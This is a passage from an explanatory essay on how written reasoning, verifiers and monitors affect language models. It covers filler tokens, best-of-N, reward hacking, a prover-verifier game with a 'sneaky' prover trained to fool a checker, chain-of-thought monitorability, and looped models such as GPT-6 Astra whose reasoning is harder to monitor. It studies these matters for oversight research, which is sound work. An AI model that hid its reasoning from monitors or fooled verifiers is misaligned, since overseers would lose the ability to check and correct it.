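where the sum runs over the possible values of B. Let all three be yes-or-no facts. If A is true, B is true 90% of the time. C is true 80% of the time when B is true and 20% of the time when it is false. The chance that C is true given A is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A learner that has seen A with B and B with C can work this out, even if it has never seen A with C.

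Prystawski and colleagues proved that going through the intermediate facts reduces the error in a simple case of this kind. Their idealised learner is trained only on neighbouring facts in a chain, and its training pushes every estimate slightly towards an even guess. For two facts that never appeared together in training, its direct estimate is the even guess, here 0.5. The true value is 0.74, so the error is 0.24. If the learner goes through B, its estimate is a mixture of the truth and the even guess. With a weight of 0.8 on the truth, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.692, and the error falls to 0.048.

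The researchers then trained transformers on artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables. Each training example showed only a few variables, and some strongly related pairs never appeared together. Writing out intermediate variables made the models' estimates for those pairs more accurate, but only if the training examples had grouped variables that directly influence one another. The models did about as well when they chose the intermediate variables themselves as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Training on these small groups and then writing out intermediate variables also took much less data than training on examples that showed every variable.

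The question about France needs only two steps, and a large transformer has more than enough layers for that. Written steps can therefore help even with problems that a single pass could solve in principle, because the model never learned the direct connection from its training text. This probably happens often in ordinary use, where people ask about combinations of facts that no one has written about.

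### When meaningless tokens help

Neither explanation so far requires that a person can read the steps. In the cup problem, the model could write Q for position 1 and a comma for position 2, and the method would work just as well, as long as the model used this code consistently. As He and colleagues note, their theorems also apply whether or not the written reasoning is legible or faithful.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, went further and trained small transformers to write a row of meaningless dots before answering. In one task, the model has to determine whether any three two-digit codes in a list add up to 00, adding each digit position separately and keeping only the last digit of each sum. For example, in the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, since 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. The model reached 100% accuracy with the dots but could not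 solve the task without them, even after five times as many training steps.

Each dot helps by giving the network another position at which to work. At one dot it can add 10 and 73, and at another 10 and 27. It can do all these sums in the same layer because none depends on another. The next layer can check whether any code in the list brings one of the sums to 00, and the final position can collect the result.

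This does not work for the cups, because the position after the sixth swap depends on the position after the fifth. A dot is the same token whatever the network has computed, so feeding it back in carries no result to the first layer. Later dots can still use what the network computed at earlier ones, but only in a higher layer than the one that computed it, so the number of layers limits the sequential steps just as it would without the dots. In the theorems' terms, a polynomial number of dots adds gates to the circuit but no depth, so a transformer with dots can still solve only problems in TC⁰.

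The models were also hard to train to use the dots. Training succeeded when the data included examples that wrote out every sum of two codes, mixed with examples that had dots in the same places. Training on solutions whose later steps depended on earlier findings, as is usual in human reasoning, did not teach the models to use dots. This may be why Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, which were trained mostly on human text, gained nothing from filler on standard tests.

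Newer models do gain a little from filler tokens. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that placing 50 counting tokens between the question and the answer raised the accuracy of Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, from 27.3% to 35.6% on a task that involved adding two facts. DeepSeek V3 improved from 61% to 70% on a task about the positions of letters. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected, because the network has not yet received the question at those positions. These gains are modest compared with those from real written steps, but they come from computation that a supervisor cannot see by reading the text.

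Sentence order also seems to matter little once the reasoning is finished. He et al. shuffled the sentences in open models' completed solutions to mathematics problems and then asked the models for the answer. Accuracy changed by at most 4.5 percentage points, although a person would struggle to follow an argument in random order. The models had already worked out the answer, so they only had to find the sentence that stated it. Shuffling individual tokens reduced accuracy as much as deleting the reasoning.

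### Why the steps are usually readable

Models probably write their reasoning in ordinary language because they learned to reason from human text, even if any consistent code would do. Pretraining data includes textbooks, worked solutions and arguments on internet forums, so a pretrained model that writes out steps will write them roughly as people do. Reinforcement learning starts from the attempts that such a model already makes, which may be why DeepSeek's R1-Zero reasoned in words despite having no reward for readability.

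The locality explanation gives another reason for models to use human words. Writing "Paris" helps a model describe the city's climate because its training text contains so much about Paris under that name. An invented symbol wouldn't help until the model learned to connect it to the same facts. A private code therefore works as well as words for tracking cups, where the model only needs to remember one of five positions, but it would work much less well for questions that draw on general knowledge.

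Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on strings of artificial symbols, with no human text, and the models wrote their steps in those symbols. Writing out steps worked, but someone who did not know the code could not have followed the steps. The researchers had chosen the code, so the experiments do not show what language a model would develop on its own.

If readability comes from the training text, later training can reduce it. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) considers whether models might drift away from English at random or under fairly mild training pressure. In that case, a little pressure toward English might keep the reasoning readable without making it less faithful, but the paper leaves open whether training models to produce clean English is a good idea. A model could learn to write readable steps that no longer reflect how it reached its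 answer.

The theorems and experiments therefore support the claim that a model can solve more problems when it can do more work in sequence and build on its earlier results. This is narrower than the claim that readable reasoning makes models more capable. Human language is a convenient medium for those results in models trained on human text, but models that loop through their layers or pass activations forward can do extra sequential work without writing anything a person could read.

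## Why checking improves answers

Written steps help a model compute, but that cannot explain why OpenAI's process reward model chose better answers than its outcome reward model, since both chose from the same finished solutions. Another explanation is that better checking leads to better answers. It has three premises, and each faces a serious objection:

1. Judging an answer is often easier than producing it. However, a model that lacks the relevant knowledge or cannot carry out the check may be no better at judging than at answering.
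2. A judge can therefore select better answers, or provide rewards that train a model to write them. However, nearly every judge accepts some wrong answers, and a wider search finds more of those.
3. Visible steps make judging easier. However, they can also make a wrong answer more convincing, and with enough data a judge can learn from results alone.

### Where judging is easier than answering

Anyone can check a finished sudoku by looking for repeated numbers, but filling in the grid may take half an hour. Checking a solution is quick even for very large sudokus, while computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that no efficient method can solve them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes an experiment with a similar puzzle, which is to find a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Language models learned to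 recognise valid routes accurately but could not produce them.

Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap, but they measure it in ways that point in opposite directions. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, use the improvement that a verifier brings:

gap = accuracy of the answers the verifier keeps − accuracy of all the answers

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use the improvement that it misses:

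gap = share of questions with at least one right answer − share where the verifier picks a right one

In the main experiment by Saad-Falcon's team, the generator's first answers were right 68.4% of the time. When it generated 100 answers per question, at least one was right for 91.9% of questions, and the verifier picked a right one for 87.7%. The verifier therefore improved accuracy by 19.3 percentage points over the first answers, but fell 4.2 points short of picking a right answer whenever there was one. A larger gap means that the verifier helped more on Song and colleagues' measure, but that it missed more right answers on the other.

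Song and colleagues had models write 128 answers to each question and then judge their own answers. On mathematics problems, almost no judging method helped small models such as Llama-2 7B. With the more reliable methods, larger models removed a greater share of their errors. A given verifier also helped strong models less than weak ones, probably because a strong model's mistakes are harder to detect.

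The gap almost disappeared on factual questions. The largest model answered 41% of them correctly, and filtering changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for every model. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact in training or did not, so checking its answer adds little. On small sudokus, filtering raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter model from 9% to 26%, but smaller models of the same family did not improve because they could not carry out the check, even though it is easy.

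Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models can recognise some facts they cannot recall. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to judge statements of these facts before they could answer questions about them, and later training on other material damaged recall more than recognition.

GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern on real facts. When Davidson and colleagues asked it for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When shown a proposed score, it accepted the true one 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If Alice proposes the true score and Bob proposes a false one, the model accepts only Alice's 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's 2.4% of the time (0.20 × 0.12).

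The two results are compatible because Song and colleagues' models judged only answers they had written themselves. A model that cannot recall a score may never propose the true one, and the wrong scores it proposes are ones it already rates as plausible. Recognition helps when someone else supplies the candidate answers. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether recognition also improves best-of-N.

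### What a verifier adds by selecting

Suppose a generator is right 10% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are right and the verifier accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 90 of the 900 wrong answers, so half of the accepted answers are right. If it accepted 1% of wrong answers, it would accept nine of them, and about 91% of the accepted answers would be right.

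When most answers are wrong, rejecting wrong answers matters much more than accepting right ones. Suppose 10% of answers are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Half of the answers it accepts will be right. If it accepted every right answer but still accepted 10% of the wrong ones, that share would rise only to 53%.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that makes N attempts and returns one of the accepted answers at random:

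P(right) = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here s is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, and a is the share that are both right and accepted. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. As N grows, this chance approaches 1, so the system's accuracy approaches a/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. In the example, a is 0.09 for both verifiers, while s is 0.18 for the weaker one and 0.099 for the stricter one.

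| Attempts | At least one is right | System is right, 10% of wrong answers accepted | System is right, 1% of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 31% | 37% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 80% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% | 90% |

When the model makes only one attempt, the verifier lowers accuracy, because it sometimes rejects a right answer and there is no other to return. Iyengar found the same effect with an agent that repairs software, where filtering its only attempt through a verifier cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

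The table assumes that all problems are equally hard, which makes extra attempts look more useful than they are. Llama-3-8B solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If that rate applied to every problem, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves about a third of the problems.

The same arithmetic applies when a developer trains a model on the accepted answers. A model that imitated them perfectly would go from 10% to 50% correct with the weaker verifier. Another round might achieve nothing, because the remaining wrong answers are ones the verifier has already accepted. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had approved, the benefit of filtering nearly vanished within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The answers also became less varied, and the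 researchers suspect the models were settling on wrong answers to some questions.

### Why a wide search finds the verifier's mistakes

In Iyengar's formula, more attempts never reduce accuracy, because the system treats all accepted answers alike. Many systems instead return the answer with the highest score, so their accuracy over many attempts depends on whether the highest-scoring answers are correct.

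Suppose again that 10% of answers are right, and that the verifier scores them above ordinary wrong answers. But one answer in 1,000 contains a mistake that the verifier scores higher than anything else. The system is right if its N attempts include a right answer and none of these mistakes:

P(right) = 0.999ᴺ − 0.899ᴺ

The chance of selecting a correct answer is then 65% with ten attempts and 95% with 50, but only 37% with 1,000. A flaw that hardly matters over a few attempts determines the result when there are enough of them. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy fall after 400 candidates, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a rise followed by a fall as a common pattern with reward models. Using several reward models together reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

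Noisy preference labels can make best-of-N results start to decline at a much smaller N. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which 25% of the labels were noisy, about the rate at which real annotators disagree. In that experiment, results got worse once N exceeded 16.

This kind of over-optimisation does not always occur. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists steady improvement as one possible outcome of stronger selection, and *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found reward hacking on some datasets but not on others. The example above suggests that a wider search keeps helping if the highest scores mostly go to right answers.

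Even when a verifier only accepts or rejects, the answers it accepts are less reliable on hard problems. The stricter verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers. If the generator solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, then among 100,000 attempts the verifier accepts 90 of the 100 right answers and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones. Only 8% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 91% on the easier problems. An answer that passes after hundreds of failures therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passes at once. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that human experts rechecked accepted answers and found more of them wrong on problems that had needed more attempts.

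In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much more thorough set. They counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and an incorrect program that passed the basic tests as a loss, and they varied the size of that loss. For realistic losses, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. For some weak models and large losses, the best number was zero.

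A weak model cannot always catch up with a strong one by trying more often. If only 70% of the weak model's programs that pass the check are correct, more attempts won't bring it level with a model that is right 80% of the time on a single attempt.

Tests that catch nearly all of a weak model's wrong programs can miss many of a strong model's. Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs written by the small model Vicuna-7B passed the basic tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weak models' passing programs are wrong more often, because weak models write many more wrong programs. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. Out of 1,000 programs, 900 right ones and 31 wrong ones pass, so about 3% of the passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 5% of the time and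 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 50 right ones and about 14 wrong ones pass, so about 22% are wrong.

### Combining weak verifiers

Several verifiers can be much better than one if they make different mistakes. In the earlier example, the odds that an answer is right are 1 to 9 before checking. A right answer is nine times as likely as a wrong one to pass the weaker verifier, so each independent acceptance multiplies the odds by nine. One acceptance makes the odds even, or 50%, and three make them 81 to 1, or about 99%. If the three verifiers always accept the same answers, the probability stays at 50% after all three accept.

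Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined 33 reward models and language-model judges in a system called Weaver. The verifiers varied greatly in quality, so the system had to give the better ones more weight, but labelling enough answers to measure each one would have been expensive. Weaver instead estimates their accuracy mainly from how often they agree. If verifiers i and j make independent errors, then

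P(both accept) = q × tᵢ × tⱼ + (1 − q) × fᵢ × fⱼ

where q is the share of answers that are right, and t and f are the rates at which each verifier accepts right and wrong answers. A small labelled sample gives an estimate of q. The system can observe how often each pair of verifiers agrees, so it looks for values of t and f that fit all the pairs at once.

Weaver reached 87.7% accuracy across four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge by choosing among answers from Llama 3.3 70B. A majority vote reached 72.2%, and a plain average of ten highly ranked reward models reached 69.1%. Weaver's additional checking used a lot of computing, but a small verifier trained on its scores kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computing.

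The independence assumption is only roughly true. Each verifier the team added helped less, because the verifiers' errors overlapped on hard questions. In answers and verdicts released by the Weaver team, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Asking for nine verdicts instead of one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and hardly changed the system's accuracy.

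On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine verdicts added 4.8 percentage points when the system chose among 64 answers. Choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave about 43% accuracy, lower than using a single judge's verdict, although Saad-Falcon and colleagues had reported 72.1% on a selection of GPQA questions with a newer generator. Combining verifiers can therefore recover much of what a single verifier misses, but a developer has to measure the combination again on each new task and generator.

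### The value of locating a mistake

When a solution shows its steps, a judge can mark where it goes wrong. Suppose a solution has 16 steps, and a label says only that it is wrong. If the first mistake is equally likely to be in any step, naming that step adds log₂ 16 = 4 bits, as much information as the answers to four well-chosen yes-or-no questions. Naming the step adds less on average if some steps are more likely than others to contain the first mistake. For example, if half of all first mistakes are in the opening step and the rest are spread evenly, it adds about three bits on average.

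How much this matters depends on how often solutions are wrong. For a share q of right solutions and T steps, the average information is at most

information in a step label = H(q) + (1 − q) × log₂ T

where H(q) is the information in the label "right" or "wrong" alone. For 16 steps, the figures are:

| Solutions that are right | Outcome label | Step label |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 0.49 bits |
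| 50% | 1.00 bits | 3.00 bits |
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 4.09 bits |

A step label contains less than twice the information of an outcome label on easy problems, but 14 times as much on hard ones, where nearly every solution is wrong. This fits Lightman and colleagues' explanation of why their process reward model succeeded.

These figures compare information per label, but if a program checks the answers, 14 outcome labels cost much less than one expert's reading of a solution. With enough outcome labels, a model can also learn which step is at fault. For example, solutions that count a dozen as 10 may usually fail while otherwise similar solutions usually succeed. The theorem by Jia and colleagues gives conditions under which outcome data is enough, chiefly that the data covers the steps a new model will take.

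Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, recovered step scores from models that had already gone through ordinary reinforcement learning, without collecting any step labels. They compared how likely a model was to take a step before and after training:

step score = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

Here β is a constant that depends on how strongly training held the model to its earlier behaviour. A step that training made more likely gets a positive score. In tests on agent tasks, using these scores to choose among eight attempts worked better than using existing reward models. The scores also identified the step where a group of agents had gone wrong nearly as well as a specially trained method did. Oh and colleagues used whichever way of combining the scores worked best on each task, which makes the results look better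 than they otherwise would. Their proof is exact only for a model that training has fully optimised.

Outcome data is least likely to make up for missing step labels when almost every attempt fails, because there are too few successes to compare with. It also works poorly when solutions differ so much that steps seldom recur, or when outcomes take years to arrive.

The calculation is about labels for training a judge. Whether seeing the steps helps someone judge a single answer depends on the task. A record of how someone solved a sudoku doesn't help a checker, because the finished grid contains everything needed, whereas a theorem without its proof gives a reader almost nothing to check. Steps can also mislead readers who cannot assess them. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators accepted more wrong answers from models after RLHF because the models had learned to defend those answers better.

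### Machine-checked proof

Checking is most reliable for proofs in Lean, because the Lean checker never accepts an invalid proof unless it has a bug. If a generator proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts and the checker accepts 90% of its valid proofs, 5,000 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one accepted proof. If the checker also accepted 1% of invalid proofs, only 8% of the proofs it accepted would be valid.

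Stroebl and colleagues list several systems that use a checker to find proofs, generating candidates until the checker accepts one. If the checker rejects a valid proof, for example by running out of time, the system only has to try again.

However, the guarantee covers only the formal statement. If someone writes "for some" where the theorem requires "for every", Lean may accept a valid proof of a much easier claim, and a system that searches for any accepted proof is likely to find it. People therefore have to check whether the formal statement matches the theorem and how much of the result it covers. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six papers on spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to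 disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many such spaces, which the Lean proof does not establish.

A checker can also confirm a result it did not help find. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 conjecture that waves can focus very sharply only for short periods. The key idea was a new auxiliary equation. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and completed a version in the proof checker Lean the next day.

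The Lean version gave mathematicians a strong reason to trust the proof, but the models had found the argument before that version existed. The episode is therefore good evidence that checking can make a capable model's work trustworthy, but not that checking made the model capable. Other kinds of checking may have contributed earlier, such as rewards for correct proofs during training or criticism of drafts, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, but the order of events on October 18 and 19 doesn't show whether they did.

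A proof can also pass a machine check without people understanding it. OpenAI announced this result and two others in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" there and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of the new work.

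## Where readable reasoning and performance come apart

Reasoning can be correct without being readable, since a program can accept a proof that nobody understands. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model only for right answers made its written solutions harder for people to check, and that making them easy to check again somewhat reduced their accuracy. Later measurements show no consistent link between how capable a model is and how readable its reasoning is. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing any steps.

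### Right answers that people could not follow

The OpenAI team took a model from the GPT-4 family that had trained on some human-written mathematics and trained it further on grade-school problems by outcome-only reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose substantially, but the solutions grew longer because the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although they still ended in the right answer.

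The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions, especially on problems that model often got wrong, where human checks matter most. A reader with ten minutes might have done much better, so the experiment measured only how well people could check solutions quickly.

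### A game between a solver and a weak checker

To make the solutions checkable again, Kirchner and colleagues had a large model, the prover, write them for a much smaller one, the verifier. The prompt assigns the prover a role, either "helpful" or "sneaky". The prover's goal is to get the verifier to accept correct solutions when it is helpful and wrong ones when it is sneaky. As the verifier learns to reject the sneaky solutions, the helpful prover has to write solutions that a weak but careful reader can check.

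Training runs in rounds:

1. The verifier sees right and wrong solutions to the same problem and learns to score the right ones higher. The solutions come from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains against this verifier, with its role drawn at random for each problem.
3. The prover's new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models go back to their original parameters for the next round.

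For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions. Let V′ be the verifier's score for one solution minus the average score for the batch. If V′ is above zero, the reward is V′ when the solution suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −V′ when it does not. If V′ is zero or less, the reward is −1 either way. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5:

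| Solution | Score | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a right solution that the verifier scores low gets a reward of −1, which is worse than the −0.5 for a wrong solution that it scores fairly high. The reward puts a high verifier score ahead of correctness, so some loss of accuracy is unsurprising. The team also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well. They suspect the two roles quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to recognise mistakes.

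By the end of the game, the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model, and contractors could judge its solutions just as accurately. But it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers, a loss the team calls a legibility tax. The researchers were surprised that writing for a small model also made solutions easier for people to check.

The game worked when pretraining the verifier used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the compute used for the prover. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable, and the solutions were less accurate and hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but again hard to read. A verifier can be too weak to check anything, and a prover may more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. The team did not rule out badly chosen training settings as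 the cause.

The experiment does not show how much accuracy must be lost to make solutions readable. The helpful and sneaky provers shared one set of parameters, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy fell near the end of each round. The researchers could also have stopped the accuracy-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but easier to read. In addition, the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it to the reader. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model reason in any form and training a second to rewrite the result for people. That might avoid most of the loss in accuracy, but a clear rewritten solution would be weak evidence of how the first model reached its answer.

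### Whether weaker models can follow stronger ones

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested readability by having weak models finish the reasoning of stronger ones. They collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. Two small models, with about 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, received the first part of a chain of thought and had to reach the answer from there. The researchers repeated this with longer and longer parts, and the score was the small models' average accuracy. A chain of thought scores well if it helps a weak reader all the way through, without skipping steps that only a strong model can fill in.

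These are some of the results, with rank 1 for the most helpful reasoning:

| Model | Its own accuracy | Rank for helping weak models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and how much its reasoning helps weak readers. They say in their summary that the best-performing models rank lowest for helpfulness. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models fit that description, but Kimi-K2-Thinking is also among the most accurate and ranks first. The correlation between the 12 models' overall ranks is about −0.17, which is too weak to mean much with so few models. The results are good evidence that better models don't write more helpful reasoning, but poor evidence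 that their reasoning is less helpful.

Longer reasoning tended to help weak readers more. OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 tokens per problem on average, compared with 686 for Gemma-3-12B. But adjusting for length barely changed the negative correlation, so shorter reasoning doesn't explain why the more accurate models' reasoning helped less. The test used only problems that all 12 models had solved. A strong model may skip steps on problems it finds easy and write more on harder ones, so its reasoning could look less helpful here than it would on problems where people need to check it.

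### Monitorability during outcome-only training

A reader may want to know why a model gave an answer as well as whether the answer is right. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from what it writes and does. In one common test, researchers add a hint to a question and a second model, the monitor, reads the chain of thought to decide whether the hint influenced the answer. The score is

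monitorability = share of influenced answers recognised × share of other answers cleared

A monitor that correctly classifies 80% of the influenced answers and 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that always answers "influenced" scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed this score while they trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, by outcome-only reinforcement learning. These are the average changes for different kinds of training problem:

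| Training problems | Gain in first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Monitorability rose early and then mostly stalled. The table probably exaggerates this pattern, because the first column uses the highest score reached in the first 300 steps and the second measures change from that peak. Random variation in the scores would inflate the peak and make the later gain look too small.

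The models' accuracy kept improving in most of the runs, but it correlated weakly and inconsistently with monitorability. In mathematics, the correlation was positive for the smaller model and negative for the larger one. Training on instructions alone gave the largest early gain in monitorability, but it was the one case where general performance did not steadily improve. Adding a stage of instruction training after the other subjects raised the 4-billion-parameter model's best score from 0.54 to 0.64.

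Xiong and colleagues also looked inside the models. Monitorability rose as responses became less varied and the models paid more attention to the prompt. A monitor could learn more from the written reasoning, even though the answers did not seem to depend on it more. Results from two small models are weak evidence about the largest ones, but OpenAI saw a similar pattern in two of its own large training runs, where monitorability rose in the first steps and then changed little.

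### Longer reasoning and the monitorability tax

That result comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which used 13 tests in 24 settings. Some tests used hints, and others used problems that only a few methods can solve, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems. Experts listed the possible methods, and the monitor had to identify which one the model had used.

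OpenAI found that monitoring worked much better with access to the chain of thought than with only actions and answers, and that models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A longer chain of thought gives a monitor more to read, and it may also include steps that would otherwise stay inside the network. Xiong and colleagues found that allowing longer responses during training could reduce the gain in monitorability even when performance improved. The two results are compatible because OpenAI varied how long finished models reasoned, rather than response length during training.

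Larger models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, because they do more computation per token. OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of about 100, gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning, and compared them at equal performance. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor.

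The small model needed more computing to do this, and OpenAI calls the extra computing a monitorability tax. Suppose a large model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens and a model a tenth of its size needs 20,000. Computing per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the small model uses about 20,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 1,000 = 2 times as much computing in total. On Leike's scale that is a tax of 100%. The developer could instead use the extra computing to let the large model reason for longer, which would give slightly better performance but less monitorable reasoning. The small model may also take longer to answer, which OpenAI did not count.

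The size of the tax is only roughly known. OpenAI trained each model once, and one of the mid-sized models did not fit the trend, perhaps by chance. The performance tests covered mathematics, science and programming, the same subjects the models were trained on.

A developer may be able to use extra compute for monitorability only when it is needed. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper on these experiments, describes asking a model a follow-up question about its answer and giving the monitor the new chain of thought. This helped most when the model had reasoned briefly the first time. The new chain of thought was more informative than the model's reply to the follow-up question.

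### Reasoning that stays inside the network

A transformer that reasons in writing feeds its results back into its first layer as text. At the end of each pass, the model uses a long list of numbers in its top layer to choose a token, and normally only that token goes back in. A model with continuous thoughts feeds the list itself back in, and can do this many times before it writes anything.

In the cup problem, such a model could record the ball's position in the list after every swap and write only the final answer. The list can also hold far more information than a token. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. A list of 4,096 16-bit numbers has room for 65,536 bits, although a network would use only part of that. A person has no obvious way to read the list, since it does not have to correspond to any word.

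A survey by Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, describes a version from August 2026 that feeds back both the token and the list. With this version, a model with a billion parameters wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems without losing accuracy. The effect disappeared after the model was trained to follow instructions. The researchers did not check whether making the model larger would alone have shortened its reasoning.

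A looped transformer adds computation within each token by passing the activations through the same stack of layers more than once before the model chooses a token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice. It stores the parameters of 22 layers but does the sequential work of 44, with about as much computation as 44 separate layers would need. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192.

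Looping adds depth, but the depth is still limited. In the experiments by He and colleagues, doubling a network's layers let it follow nearly four times as many rotations without written steps. If a second loop works about as well as extra layers, it would allow a similar increase, but the model would still fail on a long enough series. Continuous thoughts have no such limit, because the model can keep adding passes. A looped model can also write out its reasoning, so looping does not replace the text.

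The extra depth seems to help reasoning more than knowledge. Raschka describes a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can run its loop any number of times. Its scores on a common-sense test stopped improving after about eight loops, while its scores on programming and grade-school mathematics benefited from more loops. In another study, looping hardly changed how many facts a model could store but improved its multi-step mathematics.

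Developers also have a financial reason to use looped models, which can improve performance by doing more work between one written token and the next. A September 2026 study compared looped and ordinary models matched for compute per token, number of parameters and memory. It estimated that the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training compute to predict text equally well.

### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

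In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra uses looping, also known as recurrent depth. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that one prominent safety researcher said this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, if the report was true. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited how much looping it used and that the report had caused undue alarm.

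Raschka considers it very likely that Astra uses looping but treats the report as unconfirmed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra's depth of computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would fit a model that runs its layers twice, but also one with up to twice as many ordinary layers. Either way, the extra depth is small compared with the thousands of tokens a model can write while it reasons.

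The evidence that Astra shows less of its reasoning is stronger than the evidence about how OpenAI built it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers saw less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's documentation for the model also describes some loss of monitorability, mostly where the reasoning was shorter and less informative.

Reasoning can become shorter for the harmless reason that a model makes fewer mistakes and so writes less to correct them. Raschka points out that OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results, and few people worried about Sol. But this cannot explain why one model does better than another when neither writes any reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, notes that Astra can do much more than Sol without written reasoning,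 and that OpenAI denies that the architecture is the reason.

### Perplexity and answers without written steps

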